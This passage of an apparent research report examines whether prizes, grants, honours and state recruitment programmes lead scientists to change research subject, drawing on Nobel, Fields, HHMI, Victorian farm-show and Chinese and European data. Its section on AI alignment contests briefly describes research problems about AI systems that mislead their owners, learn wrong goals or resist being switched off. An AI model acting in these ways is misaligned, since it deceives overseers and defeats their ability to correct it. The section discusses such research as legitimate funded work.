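The Nobel Prize is a better test, because few scientists can predict the year they will win it. In *Scientific elite revisited*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2020) assembled the publication records of 545 laureates. They estimated that laureates had a 14.2% chance of studying a new topic after the prize, compared with 1.8% if the topics of their papers were shuffled at random. The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn, for instance, worked almost exclusively on one family of molecules until he won in 1987. He spent most of the next decade studying how molecules assemble themselves, a subject he had never published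 on.

The impact of the laureates' papers fell by about 11% in the year after the prize but recovered within four years, and the number of papers did not fall. Funding per laureate stayed roughly constant, so extra research money probably did not cause the change of subject. Li and colleagues think that the laureates were following their own interests. The topics they chose were less popular than their old ones, which should concern funders who hope that famous scientists will move towards fashionable subjects.

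### More money or more years

Honours and tenure change many things at once. A survey by Myers and Tham isolates the two things a funder can most easily adjust, the size and length of a grant. In it, 4,175 professors imagined a grant with no set topic, worth \$100,000 to \$2 million and lasting two to ten years. Each then chose the two most important changes the money would allow from a list of five.

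| Change | Share of professors who picked it |
|---|---|
| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Work faster | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% |

If the professors had picked at random, each option would have got 40%. Fewer than that chose to move to less related work. Myers and Tham estimate that raising the grant from \$100,000 to \$2 million lowers that share by about five percentage points and raises the share who would enlarge existing projects by about eight. The first effect is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of effects they tested. One possible explanation is that exploring a new subject costs little at first, but expanding the work requires finding people with rare skills. Several small grants may therefore encourage more exploration than one large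 grant.

Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. An untenured professor with a ten-year grant still faces the university's tenure decision in a few years, so the extra years offer little protection. This fits the HHMI results, since most of HHMI's investigators had tenure or were close to it.

Myers and Tham also asked what the extra years are worth. They showed each professor a shorter grant and asked how large a longer one would have to be to seem equally good. They then assumed that a professor values a grant of $A$ dollars over $D$ years at

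$$A^{\gamma} D^{1-\gamma}$$

and estimated $\gamma$ at about 0.77. A 1% increase in money is therefore worth more than three times as much as a 1% increase in time. By this formula, a professor offered \$1 million over four years would accept eight years only if the total were at least \$810,000. Doubling the length is worth just 19% of the money.

In 2015 the NIH began offering some researchers grants that were about 30% longer but provided 10–20% less total funding. The formula implies that the average professor would give up only about 8% of the funding for that extension. Researchers had mixed reactions, and some feared they would have to lay people off.

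Professors who disliked risk, found it harder to raise money or needed less equipment valued longer grants more highly, so a funder who offers longer but smaller grants to encourage bold research may draw the most cautious researchers. Only about 3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed are in the sample, though their funding and publications closely resembled those of the rest. HHMI has since extended its appointments to seven years, on the grounds that stable support allows scientists "to take more risk".

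### Who chooses the new subject

Scientists with more freedom can change subject, but the funder doesn't choose the new one. Suppose the foundation could give Hallam something as liberating as a Fields Medal. At most 30 of the 73 fields are familiar to a medallist, which leaves at least 43 that aren't. If medallists spread their unfamiliar papers evenly, each of those 43 would get about 0.6% of a medallist's output, or one paper about every 57 years at three papers a year. In practice, medallists move into some fields more than others, but nothing makes them favour the one a funder cares about.

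HHMI avoids this problem by choosing people who already work in the areas it wants to support. An investigator who moves from Huntington's disease to autism is still doing the biomedical research that HHMI exists to fund. The foundation could do the same by giving open-ended grants to mathematicians who already work on the spread of disease. Some would move to other topics, but many would probably stay close enough to be useful. This would not recruit Hallam, though, because she might become curious about electricity markets or the history of money instead.

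A foundation that wants to recruit outsiders could use this evidence to decide when to approach them. The NIH calls showed that steering a settled scientist to a chosen topic is expensive. Someone who has just won a major honour may be looking for a new subject anyway, so a good introduction to hospital infections might cost far less then. None of these studies tested that idea, but the foundation could, by inviting a random half of recent award winners to spend a month with its epidemiologists.

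## Prizes for solving a problem or for work in a field

The foundation could offer an inducement prize, a reward announced in advance for solving a stated problem, instead of choosing a scientist to fund. For example, it could promise \$1 million to whoever first finds a way to predict outbreaks of drug-resistant infection, and let people decide for themselves whether to try. It could also give a recognition prize, which honours work already done, to someone who studies infections, and hope that this draws others to the subject.

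Good evidence on either kind of prize is scarce. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found only a few studies that compared a prize with a convincing estimate of what would have happened without it. Challenge Works (2026), which designs prizes and so has an interest in showing that they work, also wants more studies measuring the effect of present-day prizes.

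### When a prize is worth entering

A grant pays for effort and a prize pays only for success, so people who enter a contest and lose have to bear the cost themselves. Someone who cares only about money should enter if

$$pV + s > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of winning, $V$ is the prize, $c$ is the cost of the work, and $s$ is whatever the work is worth to the entrant apart from the prize, such as a paper or a product to sell.

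Suppose Hallam would need a year to compete seriously for the \$1 million. She would give up research and consulting that she values at \$250,000, and she would need \$50,000 of data and help. As a newcomer among experienced rivals, she puts her chance of winning at 10%. Nadia, a fictitious statistics graduate who works for an insurance company, would work on the problem for six months of evenings, which she values at \$15,000. She has a 3% chance of winning. The table leaves out $s$ for now.

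| | Hallam | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | \$300,000 | \$15,000 |
| Chance of winning | 10% | 3% |
| Expected prize | \$100,000 | \$30,000 |
| Expected gain | −\$200,000 | +\$15,000 |
| Smallest prize worth entering for | \$3 million | \$500,000 |

The contest attracts Nadia but not Hallam, although Hallam is more than three times as likely to win. Tripling the prize might not change this, because a bigger prize attracts more rivals, which lowers Hallam's chance of winning. If her chance fell to 5%, she would need a \$6 million prize to enter. Raising $s$ would be cheaper. If she could publish her attempt in a good journal whether or not she won, and valued that at \$220,000, she would enter for the original \$1 million.

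Nadia has a 97% chance of losing her \$15,000 worth of effort, which she can afford because she has a job. A junior researcher who spent the last two years of a contract on the same contest could not afford to lose, even if the average gain looked just as good.

Contestants often spend far more than they can expect to win. According to *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), 26 teams spent more than \$100 million competing for a \$10 million prize for private spaceflight. That is about \$3.8 million a team, while an equal share of the prize would have been \$385,000. The teams must have wanted something besides the money, such as publicity or a start in a new industry. A contest for academics offers little of either unless their colleagues respect it.

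The judges must also be able to check whether someone has won. The foundation could keep a year of records from 50 hospitals secret and score each entry on how well it predicts them. A sponsor may lack the technical knowledge to write such a rule, as *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014) points out in discussing a car-design contest. For example, if hospitals test more patients once staff suspect an outbreak, an entry could score well just by counting tests, but it would be no use as a warning.

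Entrants also need to trust the sponsor to pay. The British government offered £20,000 in 1714 for an instrument that could measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but after a bitter dispute over the conditions he had to wait until 1773 for part of the money.

Unlike the offers discussed so far, an inducement prize doesn't require the funder to know who could solve the problem. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study by Jeppesen and Lakhani of 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on a website, with over 12,000 scientists taking part. People whose expertise was further from a problem's field were more likely to solve it. This is encouraging for a foundation that wants economists to think about infections. However, someone who solves a posted problem can collect the money and return to their usual work, so a successful contest may not redirect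 anybody.

### Ploughs, reapers and medals

The strongest evidence on inducement prizes comes from Victorian farm machinery. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year from 1839 to 1939, and announced a year ahead which types of machine could win prizes. Its engineers tested the entries, for example by measuring how much force each plough needed. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn because no entry worked well enough. They awarded it the next year to an improved machine by the American inventor Cyrus McCormick.

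Brunt and colleagues collected 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and compared them with British patents. They had to account for the fact that the Society and inventors could have been responding to the same trends. If the Society offered prizes for steam ploughs because many inventors had started building them, patents on steam ploughs would rise that year even if the prizes had no effect.

The Society's rules solved this problem from 1856 to 1872, when its prizes followed a fixed three-year cycle adopted in 1855. The prizes went to machines for tillage and drainage one year, for growing and harvesting crops the next, and for preparing crops and cattle feed in the third. Because the Society had set the cycle in advance, its choice of prizes could not depend on which machines were exciting that year, so Brunt and colleagues could compare the same type of machine in years with and without prizes.

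The working paper and the 2012 journal article give slightly different estimates, and the table uses the article's, as reported by Kudymowa and colleagues. The rows on entries cover the whole century, but the rows on patents cover only the years of the fixed cycle.

| Change in the prizes | Outcome | Working paper | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | Entries | +7% | +11% |
| One more medal | Entries | +12% | +11% |
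| Twice as many money prizes of the same average value | Entries | +23% | +33% |
| Twice as much prize money | Patents | under +1% | +1% |
| One more medal | Patents | +8% | +8% |
| One more gold medal | Patents | +12–16% | +12–15% |

Medals had a larger effect than money. In the years of the fixed cycle, a gold medal raised entries by 144% in one version of the analysis. This estimate is shaky because the Society often offered cash and a gold medal for the same machine, and the effect is not statistically significant in some versions that also count the cash. Among money prizes, only the number on offer mattered, not the size. A typical prize was only about a third of the price of a single machine, so it did not cover an inventor's costs. Winners could advertise the Society's approval to farmers, and about 100,000 people came to a typical show.

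Across the whole century the prizes had no detectable effect on patents. This is surprising, as Kudymowa and colleagues noted, because favouring fashionable machines would have made the Society's prizes look more effective than they were. But the Society also aimed prizes at machines that lagged, such as reapers, where British makers were well behind the Americans, and this would have made the prizes look less effective. Inventors may also have responded better to prizes on the fixed cycle because it gave them more notice.

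The Royal Society of Arts also offered prizes for inventions, but its scheme failed. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017) reports that the society came to regard its own efforts as "futile" because of its hostility to patents, and turned to lobbying for a stronger patent system. The agricultural society, by contrast, let inventors enter machines that they had patented or meant to patent. In the entry rule, $s$ was therefore large for a plough maker with a patent and a farm show full of customers.

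### Whether the inventors changed subject

Economists who study prizes usually treat redirection as a nuisance. If a medal leads a plough maker to work on reapers instead, the country gains a reaper but loses a plough, and total invention may not rise. The foundation's prize is meant to cause this kind of switch.

Sources differ on whether the prizes boosted innovation partly by redirecting existing inventive work. In the working paper, Brunt and colleagues wrote that the boost "cannot be explained by the re-direction of existing inventive activity". A blog post, *Economics of Innovation* (2012), quotes the same conclusion from the published abstract. But according to the abstract in a catalogue entry for the article, *Inducement prizes and innovation* by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), redirection partly explains the boost.

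Of 705 inventors who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 did so at least twice, and 95 of those switched to a different type of machine. Brunt and colleagues tested whether the same person was more likely to switch when the new type had a prize, and found no significant link for either money or medals. The best estimates for prestigious medals pointed towards more switching, but with so few switchers they were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The evidence therefore does not support a claim that medals led many inventors to switch.

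Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the contests. In this group, a gold medal raised the number of patents that owners later paid to renew, a sign of quality, by 36%, compared with 23% for all inventors. Brunt and colleagues suggest that everyone could learn from the list of prizes which machines were worth improving. In the Swedish data, too, announcing the topic of a targeted call may have influenced the research of people who won nothing.

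However, the test could not detect the kind of move the foundation wants. It compared types of farm machine, so a textile engineer who built a first reaper to win a medal would count as a new inventor, not as someone who had switched fields. Inventors patented fewer than a fifth of the entries, most often in the year of the show, about a year after the Society announced the prize. That is enough time to improve a reaper one already makes, but probably not enough for an economist to learn epidemiology.

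### Scientists who entered a race for driverless cars

The situation of scientists in a modern contest is closer to Hallam's. In 2005 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles. In a doctoral thesis that Kudymowa and colleagues summarise, Sigurdson (2021) compared professors who took part with similar professors who did not, using data on more than 1,600 scientists.

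In the ten years after the race, participants had 31% more co-authors a year, or about four more people. They published about two more papers a year than the comparison group, which published five. They also worked more often with people from other disciplines. Most of the new co-authors were not fellow contestants. Sigurdson suggests that building a car with engineers of several kinds taught professors how to work with people outside their field. If so, entering a contest could be useful training for someone like Hallam, who would need epidemiologists and doctors as colleagues.

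Sigurdson also looked at the research behind the cars. Contestants had described their work in a special journal issue, and he tracked citations of the older papers it referenced. After the race, these rose 18% more than citations of comparable robotics papers, or 36% more counting only journal articles. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a public race can show a whole field which ideas work.

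Neither result shows that participants changed subject. Professors who enter a race for robot cars may already like large collaborations. Sigurdson tried to address this by choosing a comparison group that looked equally likely to enter and by dropping the most successful teams, and the main finding held up. As with targeted grants, though, entrants may already have been changing direction.

### What happens to a topic after someone wins a prize for it

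A recognition prize can influence people who have no chance of winning it. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, linked 405 prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007 to 11,539 topics on which the winners had already published at least ten papers. They then matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for ten years and had no prize.

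They measured the gap between a prize topic and its matches as

$$\Delta_t = \log(Y_t) - \log(\tilde{Y}_t)$$

where $Y_t$ might be the number of papers on the prize topic $t$ years after the award, and $\tilde{Y}_t$ is the average for its matches. For papers, the gap after ten years was 0.335, and since $e^{0.335} - 1 = 0.40$, prize topics were producing 40% more papers.

| Ten years after the prize | Prize topics compared with their matches |
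|---|---|
| Papers | +40% |
| Citations | +33% |
| Scientists who kept publishing on the topic | +55% |
| Scientists publishing on it for the first time | +37% |
| Scientists among the discipline's 5% most cited | +47% |

The last row is the most relevant to a foundation that wants eminent scientists. Fields medallists often moved away from their old subjects, but other scientists, including well-known ones, seem to move into the subjects prizewinners are known for.

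Prizes might go to topics with more grant money, so Jin and colleagues checked a subset of 2,853 topics that had received NIH funding. Before the prize, these topics had no more NIH funding than their matches. Their funding stayed flat afterwards, but they still grew faster than the matched topics. The result was the same when every matched topic also had to have an NIH grant. This rules out NIH money as the explanation for those topics, but the check did not cover funding from companies, charities or other governments.

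It is harder to rule out that prize committees are good at spotting subjects that are about to grow. Kudymowa and colleagues think the matching brings the study close to showing cause and effect, but Jin and colleagues describe their findings as statistical links. The timing gives some reason for caution, because growth sped up in the first year after the prize, and papers published that year were usually begun before the announcement. Relabelling could also produce a quick rise, because the study's database sorted papers into topics by their text, and authors have good reason to mention a subject that has just won a prize.

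Topics with prizes grew most when the prize honoured recent work, and they also grew more when the prize belonged to a single discipline. Prize money was a weaker predictor of growth. Citations grew 14.6% more for topics whose prizes honoured work one standard deviation more recent, compared with 1.9% more for topics whose prizes carried any money. A foundation with \$1 million might therefore do better to give a modest award every year for new work on infections than to spend it all on honouring one famous career.

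Prizes can also drive other scientists away from a topic. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart found that when a scientist received an HHMI appointment, papers by others working on similar topics later drew fewer citations, perhaps because researchers left the area to the winner. According to Kudymowa and colleagues, the effect reversed for topics that had previously drawn very little attention. Funders of neglected subjects therefore have less reason to worry about this.

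### How the most prestigious prizes work

A new prize has to compete for attention with many old ones. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026), in *The “Missing Nobels”*, screened about 2,700 scientific prizes and ranked the 99 most prestigious that are open to scientists worldwide. Their index combines expert ratings, Wikipedia views, news mentions, prize money and age. Half of the 99 began after 1980 and a third after 2000, so a new prize can become prestigious within a few decades. But the recent successes had powerful backers. Norway's government set up the Abel Prize in mathematics, which now pays about \$750,000, and Britain's government set up an engineering prize worth about \$650,000.

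Prizes with more money get somewhat more attention. Among prizes of the same age, 1% more money was associated with 0.08% more Wikipedia views and 0.18% more news mentions. If the money is the cause, doubling it would increase views by about 6% and news mentions by about 13%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a prize's prestige could instead attract donors. The Fields Medal ranks fifth on their list despite its small cash award.

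Most of these prizes do nothing to steer what the winner does next. The median award is \$167,000 per winner. Of the 91 prizes that pay cash, only four set any conditions on how winners spend it, and only three of the 99 are for early- or mid-career scientists. The Balzan Prizes are an exception, since winners must use half the award to fund projects by young researchers. The foundation could copy this by honouring a leading epidemiologist and requiring that half the money pay for mathematicians new to the subject. The prize would then recruit people directly, in addition to any influence it had through prestige.

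The prizes are also unevenly spread across fields. Each year physics and astronomy receive about five of these awards per thousand academics at top US universities, while computer science receives about 1.4. None of the 99 is specific to artificial intelligence. A serious new prize for AI alignment would therefore have few established rivals, but it also couldn't draw on the prestige of an existing prize.

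### Contests for ideas about AI alignment

Funders have tried several smaller contests in alignment. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019, invited written work on almost any part of the subject. The rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The first two paid \$15,000 each, or about \$400 an entry. By the entry rule, that was too little for anyone whose time is valuable to start a new line of research, so the contest mostly rewarded people who would have written something anyway.

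Its winners fit this description. Scott Garrabrant, who won in the first round, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit already devoted to the problem. The top prize in the second round went to a paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University. The contest did reach an established professor in Hutter, but he had been working on the theory of general AI since about 2000, so the prize did not change his field.

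The fall in entries is harder to explain. Losers may have been discouraged. In an experiment by Hofstetter and colleagues that Kudymowa and colleagues describe, 37% of people came back for a second contest when the first had a single prize, compared with 50% when the first had many smaller prizes. The small community of people ready to write about alignment may also have used up its best ideas in the first two rounds.

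In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies alignment theory, set a narrower problem and paid much more. It asked how to get an AI to report what it knows, a problem ARC calls "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, an AI guarding a diamond may have worked out that a thief has taken it, while its owners see nothing wrong because the thief has faked the camera images. Entrants had to propose a way of training the AI to tell its owners. ARC then looked for a counterexample in which the trained AI would still mislead them.

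Counterexamples gave ARC a partial way to check answers. No test could prove that a proposal worked, but a counterexample could show that it failed, and other people could follow the argument. ARC could therefore reward a proposal that forced it to find a new counterexample, even if the proposal did not solve the problem.

ARC awarded 32 prizes and paid out \$274,000 in all. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the earliest entries were 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC paid \$70,000 for them, an average of \$2,800 a person. For 40 hours of work, that is \$70 an hour, which is good pay for a student but poor pay for a senior professor. Someone who valued their time at \$200 an hour would have had to finish in 14 hours, including the time to read the long report that explained the problem.

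The largest award in that batch, \$20,000, went to Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard, who later moved into alignment research and joined the AI company Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, who won \$10,000 alone and shared another \$5,000 with Holly Mandel, worked at OpenAI and later joined ARC. Marks did change fields, at an age when people have less to lose by doing so. The contest may have helped him decide, or he may have entered because he was already leaning towards alignment.

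The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022 as two \$100,000 contests, drew 118 submissions. One contest was about AI systems that behave well in training but have learned the wrong goal. The other was about how to design an AI that does useful work without resisting being switched off. This second problem suits decision theorists, because solving it means working out what kind of preferences such an AI would need. Its entrants included Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who was then an early-career research fellow at an Oxford institute interested in the long-term future. He kept working on the problem after the contest closed and has since published on it in *Philosophical Studies*. His position had already put him much closer to the topic than Hallam is to infections.

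Recent contests have moved towards results that judges can check. SafeBench, a \$250,000 competition from the Center for AI Safety, announced its winners in 2025. It rewarded benchmarks, which are standard tests of an AI system, on safety topics broader than alignment. Two of its top prizes went to teams that included well-known professors, such as Percy Liang at Stanford and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich. A benchmark is also a publishable paper, so $s$ was high, and entering took almost no extra work for a team that had already written one. This attracted senior academics, but it also means the contest probably didn't redirect their research. OpenAI ran a \$500,000 contest in 2025 for finding hidden flaws, such as deception, in one of its openly released models, where judges could try to reproduce each flaw.

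### Whether large prizes look suspect to academics

Some people object that contests like ARC's put off the academics they are meant to attract. ARC set the problem, judged the answers and paid the winners. Marks won \$20,000 for a single proposal, more than a Fields Medal pays. A mathematician who had never heard of ARC might reasonably wonder why a small organisation was paying so much for a few pages, and colleagues deciding on a promotion would have no idea how much weight to give the prize. ARC's first results also show that the contest drew on a small circle of people. ARC would have given \$15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

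ARC's handling of that case partly answers the objection, because it applied its rule and disclosed the conflict. It also promised to release summaries of the proposals with the counterexamples, which would let a sceptical mathematician check the judges' decisions. Grant panels seldom disclose that much. The large sums are also defensible, because Nadia and others without a university salary can't work for prestige alone.

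But openness about the reasoning doesn't give an academic the standing that a respected medal does. The Victorian inventors valued the agricultural society's approval because farmers trusted its tests, and a prize from an unknown society would have done little to help them sell ploughs. An alignment funder could ask a mathematical or computer science society to choose the judges, have them read entries without the authors' names, and arrange for a journal to publish the best ones. This would make winning more valuable, and also make a good entry that lost more valuable. It would be slower, and the funder might lose some control over what counts as progress, since judges from outside the field might reward elegant theorems that have little to do with the safety of real systems.

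## State programmes that pay scientists to move country

Some governments pay scientists abroad to move to universities and institutes in their country, whereas a prize leaves its winner in the same job and place. The offers usually combine pay, money for a laboratory and help for the family. Hallam's foundation would want to know whether scientists who move full-time also change their research subject. Most of the research on these programmes counts papers and citations, which can't settle that question, but it does show who accepts and what the money buys.

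### Who turned China's offer down

China's government set up the Young Thousand Talents programme in 2010 for researchers under 40 who had trained abroad, and required them to move to China full-time. The programme made offers to more than 3,500 people between 2011 and 2017, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). Inside Higher Ed reported that recruits received 500,000 yuan (about \$74,000) tax-free and a grant of 1–3 million yuan (\$148,000–\$444,000) to start a laboratory. Their new universities often added research money and places for doctoral students. People of any nationality could apply, but Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* notes that few non-Chinese researchers took part.

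Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied the first four rounds of Young Thousand Talents offers, made from 2011 to 2013, in an article in *Science* (2023). They compared people who accepted with 73 who declined. Sources differ on how many accepted. *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, gives 399. The caption of the article's own figure, reprinted in Yirka's *China's Young Thousand Talents program found to be largely successful* (2023), gives 339, as do several news reports.

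| Before the offer | Accepted (339) | Declined (73) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year | \$4,439 | \$30,365 |

Even the smallest start-up grant equalled about five years of research funding for the average scientist who declined, and about 33 years for the average scientist who accepted. Those who declined therefore probably did not do so because the offer included too little research money. Most of them already had a faculty post, which they would have had to give up.

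Most recruits were postdocs or research fellows, according to HKU Business School, where Wang works. China was offering them a first chance to run a laboratory. Accepting gave a postdoc in somebody else's laboratory the freedom to choose topics, which a professor already had, whereas the rule for Hallam's decision treats that freedom as something a scientist loses by accepting. Wang said that attracting the very best would probably take a broad improvement in China's research environment as well as more money.

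The 73 are unlikely to include the most reluctant scientists, because someone with no interest in moving to China would probably not have pursued an offer. So the gap between the people the programme could attract and the leaders of each field is probably wider than the table suggests.

### What the returnees produced

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of the move by comparing the returnees with 419 scientists who had stayed abroad. These scientists had also gone to college in China and had earned doctorates at the same foreign universities, in the same fields and at about the same time. After the move, the returnees published 27% more papers. They published slightly fewer as first author but 144% more as last author, the position that laboratory sciences usually reserve for the head of the group.

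Returnees also had more research money and larger teams. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for both, the returnees' advantage in last-authored papers fell from 2.4 times their peers' output to 1.4 times. Funding and staff account for about 70% of the gain in last-authored papers and nearly all of the gain in total papers, where the returnees "barely outperformed" their peers after the adjustment. The gain is still real, because the programme supplied much of the money. But a similar grant might have raised the output of scientists who did not move by nearly as much.

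The comparison may make the programme look more effective than it is. Reviewers chose the recruits for their promise, and may have seen qualities that a publication list doesn't show. The sample also includes only returnees who worked in China for at least five years, so it leaves out anyone who struggled and left sooner.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, tried to separate the effect of the award from the effect of moving. They matched as many as they could of 1,563 recruits with scientists who had moved to China without the award, and with scientists who had not moved to another country. The table shows how much more the recruits achieved after the move.

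| Recruits compared with | Extra papers a year | Extra citations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists who moved to China without the award | 0.9 | 18% |
| Scientists who did not move | 2.1 | 34% |

Less than half of the extra output seems to come from the award. This share is a rough estimate, because Huang and colleagues matched only about 550 recruits in the first comparison but more than 1,200 in the second.

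The award helped most in fields that need equipment and staff. Shi and colleagues found the largest gains in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, and none in mathematics and theoretical physics. Hallam, like a mathematician, needs little equipment or staff, so a start-up package on the Chinese model would do little for her work.

The programme brought good mathematicians to China. *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* (2020) examined records of 953 people hired by 24 leading Chinese mathematics departments. After the programme began, the share of new staff with a doctorate from one of the world's top 50 departments outside China at least doubled at the most elite universities. However, existing mathematicians at departments that received recruits produced about 15% less than those at departments that did not, apparently because they seldom wrote papers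 with the recruits.

Other estimates of the effect on colleagues differ widely. *Bootstrapping Science* (Draca, Ash and colleagues, 2021) puts the loss at about 2% across all subjects. A 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru and three co-authors, summarised in Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, found a gain instead. At a typical institution, one more returnee was associated with a gain of about 17% in the citation-based quality of local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. The working paper covers all returnees, with or without an award, and counts only papers in highly selective journals. Strong institutions also attract more returnees, which Ru and colleagues adjusted for, but probably not completely.

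Ru and colleagues also found that the number of scientists moving back each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and that stronger performers became more likely to return than weaker ones, mainly in chemistry. Shi and colleagues studied offers from 2011 to 2013, so their findings on who declines may be out of date for chemists.

### Part-time appointments for senior scientists

The young researchers' programme grew out of the Thousand Talents Plan, which the Chinese Communist Party's personnel department created in 2008 to bring back leading scientists. According to *The Best are yet to Come* (Zweig, Kang and Wang, 2022), recruits received a bonus of 1 million yuan and a salary meant to reflect what they earned abroad. The plan also dealt with housing, schools and jobs for spouses. At first it required recruits to spend at least six months a year in China. When too few people signed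 up, its director accepted a part-time option, which soon became popular.

By the summer of 2011 the plan had 501 recruits. About 374 were academics and researchers, and roughly 275 of those were part-time. An older scheme for university professors had gone through the same change. It first asked scholars to return permanently, and recruited 488 full-time and 43 part-time in its first years. It then raised its quota of part-time posts, and from 2003 to 2011 it recruited 901 full-time and 615 part-time scholars.

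Zweig and colleagues found that part-time recruits to the Thousand Talents Plan were stronger researchers than full-time recruits, with an h-index roughly twice as high after adjustment for age, sex and field. A scientist's h-index is the largest number $h$ such that they have $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. Full-time recruits to the plan were no better than full-time recruits to the older scheme, despite the plan's larger bonus.

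Zweig and colleagues blame the research environment more than pay. New arrivals had trouble winning grants because personal relationships influenced who got them, and established administrators resisted rivals with foreign doctorates. In a 2004 web survey of 3,000 people, the strongest deterrent to returning was "the complicated nature of human relations". This evidence comes from scientists abroad and from returnees who had reason to complain, but it fits the behaviour of the scientists who accepted only part-time posts.

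An eminent scientist who takes a part-time post keeps his laboratory, students and grants at home, so he has no more reason to change his subject than he had before. Part-time posts can also change the official record without changing any research. If a professor who publishes ten papers a year adds a Chinese university to his address, China's output rises by ten papers even if he would have written all of them anyway. Zweig and colleagues did not measure how often papers were relabelled by country, rather than by topic, in this way. They argue that part-time posts gave China access to top scientists whom it would otherwise have lost completely.

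The plan often allowed or even encouraged recruits to keep their American posts, and the US Department of Justice treated it as a possible route for espionage and the theft of intellectual property. According to Axios, the department's China Initiative, which began under the first Trump administration, closed after accusations of racial profiling and the collapse of several cases. Wang says the newer programme raises fewer such concerns because its recruits work only in China. For a scientist weighing an offer from a foreign state, the risk of an investigation, like the loss of reputation, is a drawback that more pay can't easily offset.

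### Europe's offers and America's cuts

European governments began to court American scientists in 2025, when the US government was cutting research funding. Between the start of 2025 and September 2026, the US government froze or terminated 8,007 grants at three agencies and restored 5,187 of them (Birchall, 2026, *America's scientists are looking abroad. Can European business cash in?*). In May 2025 the European Union launched Choose Europe for Science, a €500 million package of grants and relocation support. The European Research Council, which funds research on any subject, now lets grant winners who move to Europe request up to €2 million in extra money, double the previous limit. More funding has followed, including €210 million for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships (Euronews, 2026, *La Commission européenne ajoute 210 millions d'euros aux bourses Marie Skłodowska-Curie*).

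France's programme offers up to €5 million for each researcher, half from the state and half from the host institution. Recipients may take a permanent or fixed-term post, and start-up funding lasts up to three years. The French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Space's *Choose France for Science* (2026) says that researchers in every discipline can apply, with a particular focus on seven areas, including climate, health and artificial intelligence. The ministry's *Profile of the first 46 recipients* (2026) shows that researchers had opened more than 2,000 applications by January 2026 but submitted only 119. A jury chose 46 people, 41 of whom came from the United States.

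The relocation money was available at the same time as the American cuts, so we can't tell from a rise in applications which mattered more. In a year, applications from the United States for the ERC's senior grants rose from 23 to 114, and applications for its early-career grants rose from 116 to 169. Scientists in Canada or Japan would be a useful comparison, because they could ask for the same relocation money but did not face the American cuts. If senior applications from such countries had doubled over the same period, we would expect 46 from the United States without the cuts, and could attribute the other 68 to the cuts.

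Losing funding at home may have made scientists more likely to accept France's offer. France made the same offer to scientists everywhere, but eight of the 41 recipients from the United States came from Columbia University, compared with two from Stanford and one each from Harvard, Princeton and MIT. Columbia had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in government funding, as Semafor's *EU looks to poach US scientists amid research funding cuts* (2026) points out. Eight people are too few to prove much, and Columbia is also strong in climate research, which featured heavily among the awards. The scheme was also partly meant for researchers who cannot continue a scientific career where they live, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Space's *The Choose France for Science programme* (2026).

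Grant cancellations at home may explain why established scientists responded so strongly. Those who declined China's offer had faculty posts and grants to lose. A professor whose government cancels her grants loses one of her main reasons to stay. The fivefold rise in senior applications to the ERC fits this explanation, although applying is far easier than moving, and many applicants will be rejected or stay at home.

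Scientists are also drawn by attachment to their own country, which a funder can't create. Thirteen of the 46 recipients were French citizens, according to Campus France's *Choose France for Science*, and most of China's recruits were Chinese-born. Marc van Essen, a Dutch professor who left the University of South Carolina for a French business school after 12 years, told Birchall that he was worried about academic freedom and pressure on international work, and did not mention money.

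### A new address and the same subject

None of these programmes required recruits to change subject, and there is little evidence that any did. Shi and colleagues counted papers but did not track their topics. The jump in last-authored papers suggests that returnees who had worked on a laboratory head's questions began to pursue their own. That may have changed what they studied, but the scientists chose the new direction, not the government.

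Huang and colleagues did measure changes of direction. If $C_0$ is the set of topics on which a scientist published before the move and $C_1$ is the set afterwards, the rate of change is

$$D_C = \frac{|C_1 - C_0|}{|C_1|}$$

or the share of the later topics that are new. A chemist who worked on batteries, catalysts and polymers, and then on batteries, catalysts, solar cells and sensors, scores two out of four, or 0.5. Huang and colleagues estimated how this score relates to the chance of ending up in the better half of a scientist's peers five years later. The table applies their estimates to someone who would have an even chance with no new topics.

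| Share of later topics that are new | Chance of above-median papers | Chance of above-median citations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 47% | 31% |
| All | 44% | 16% |

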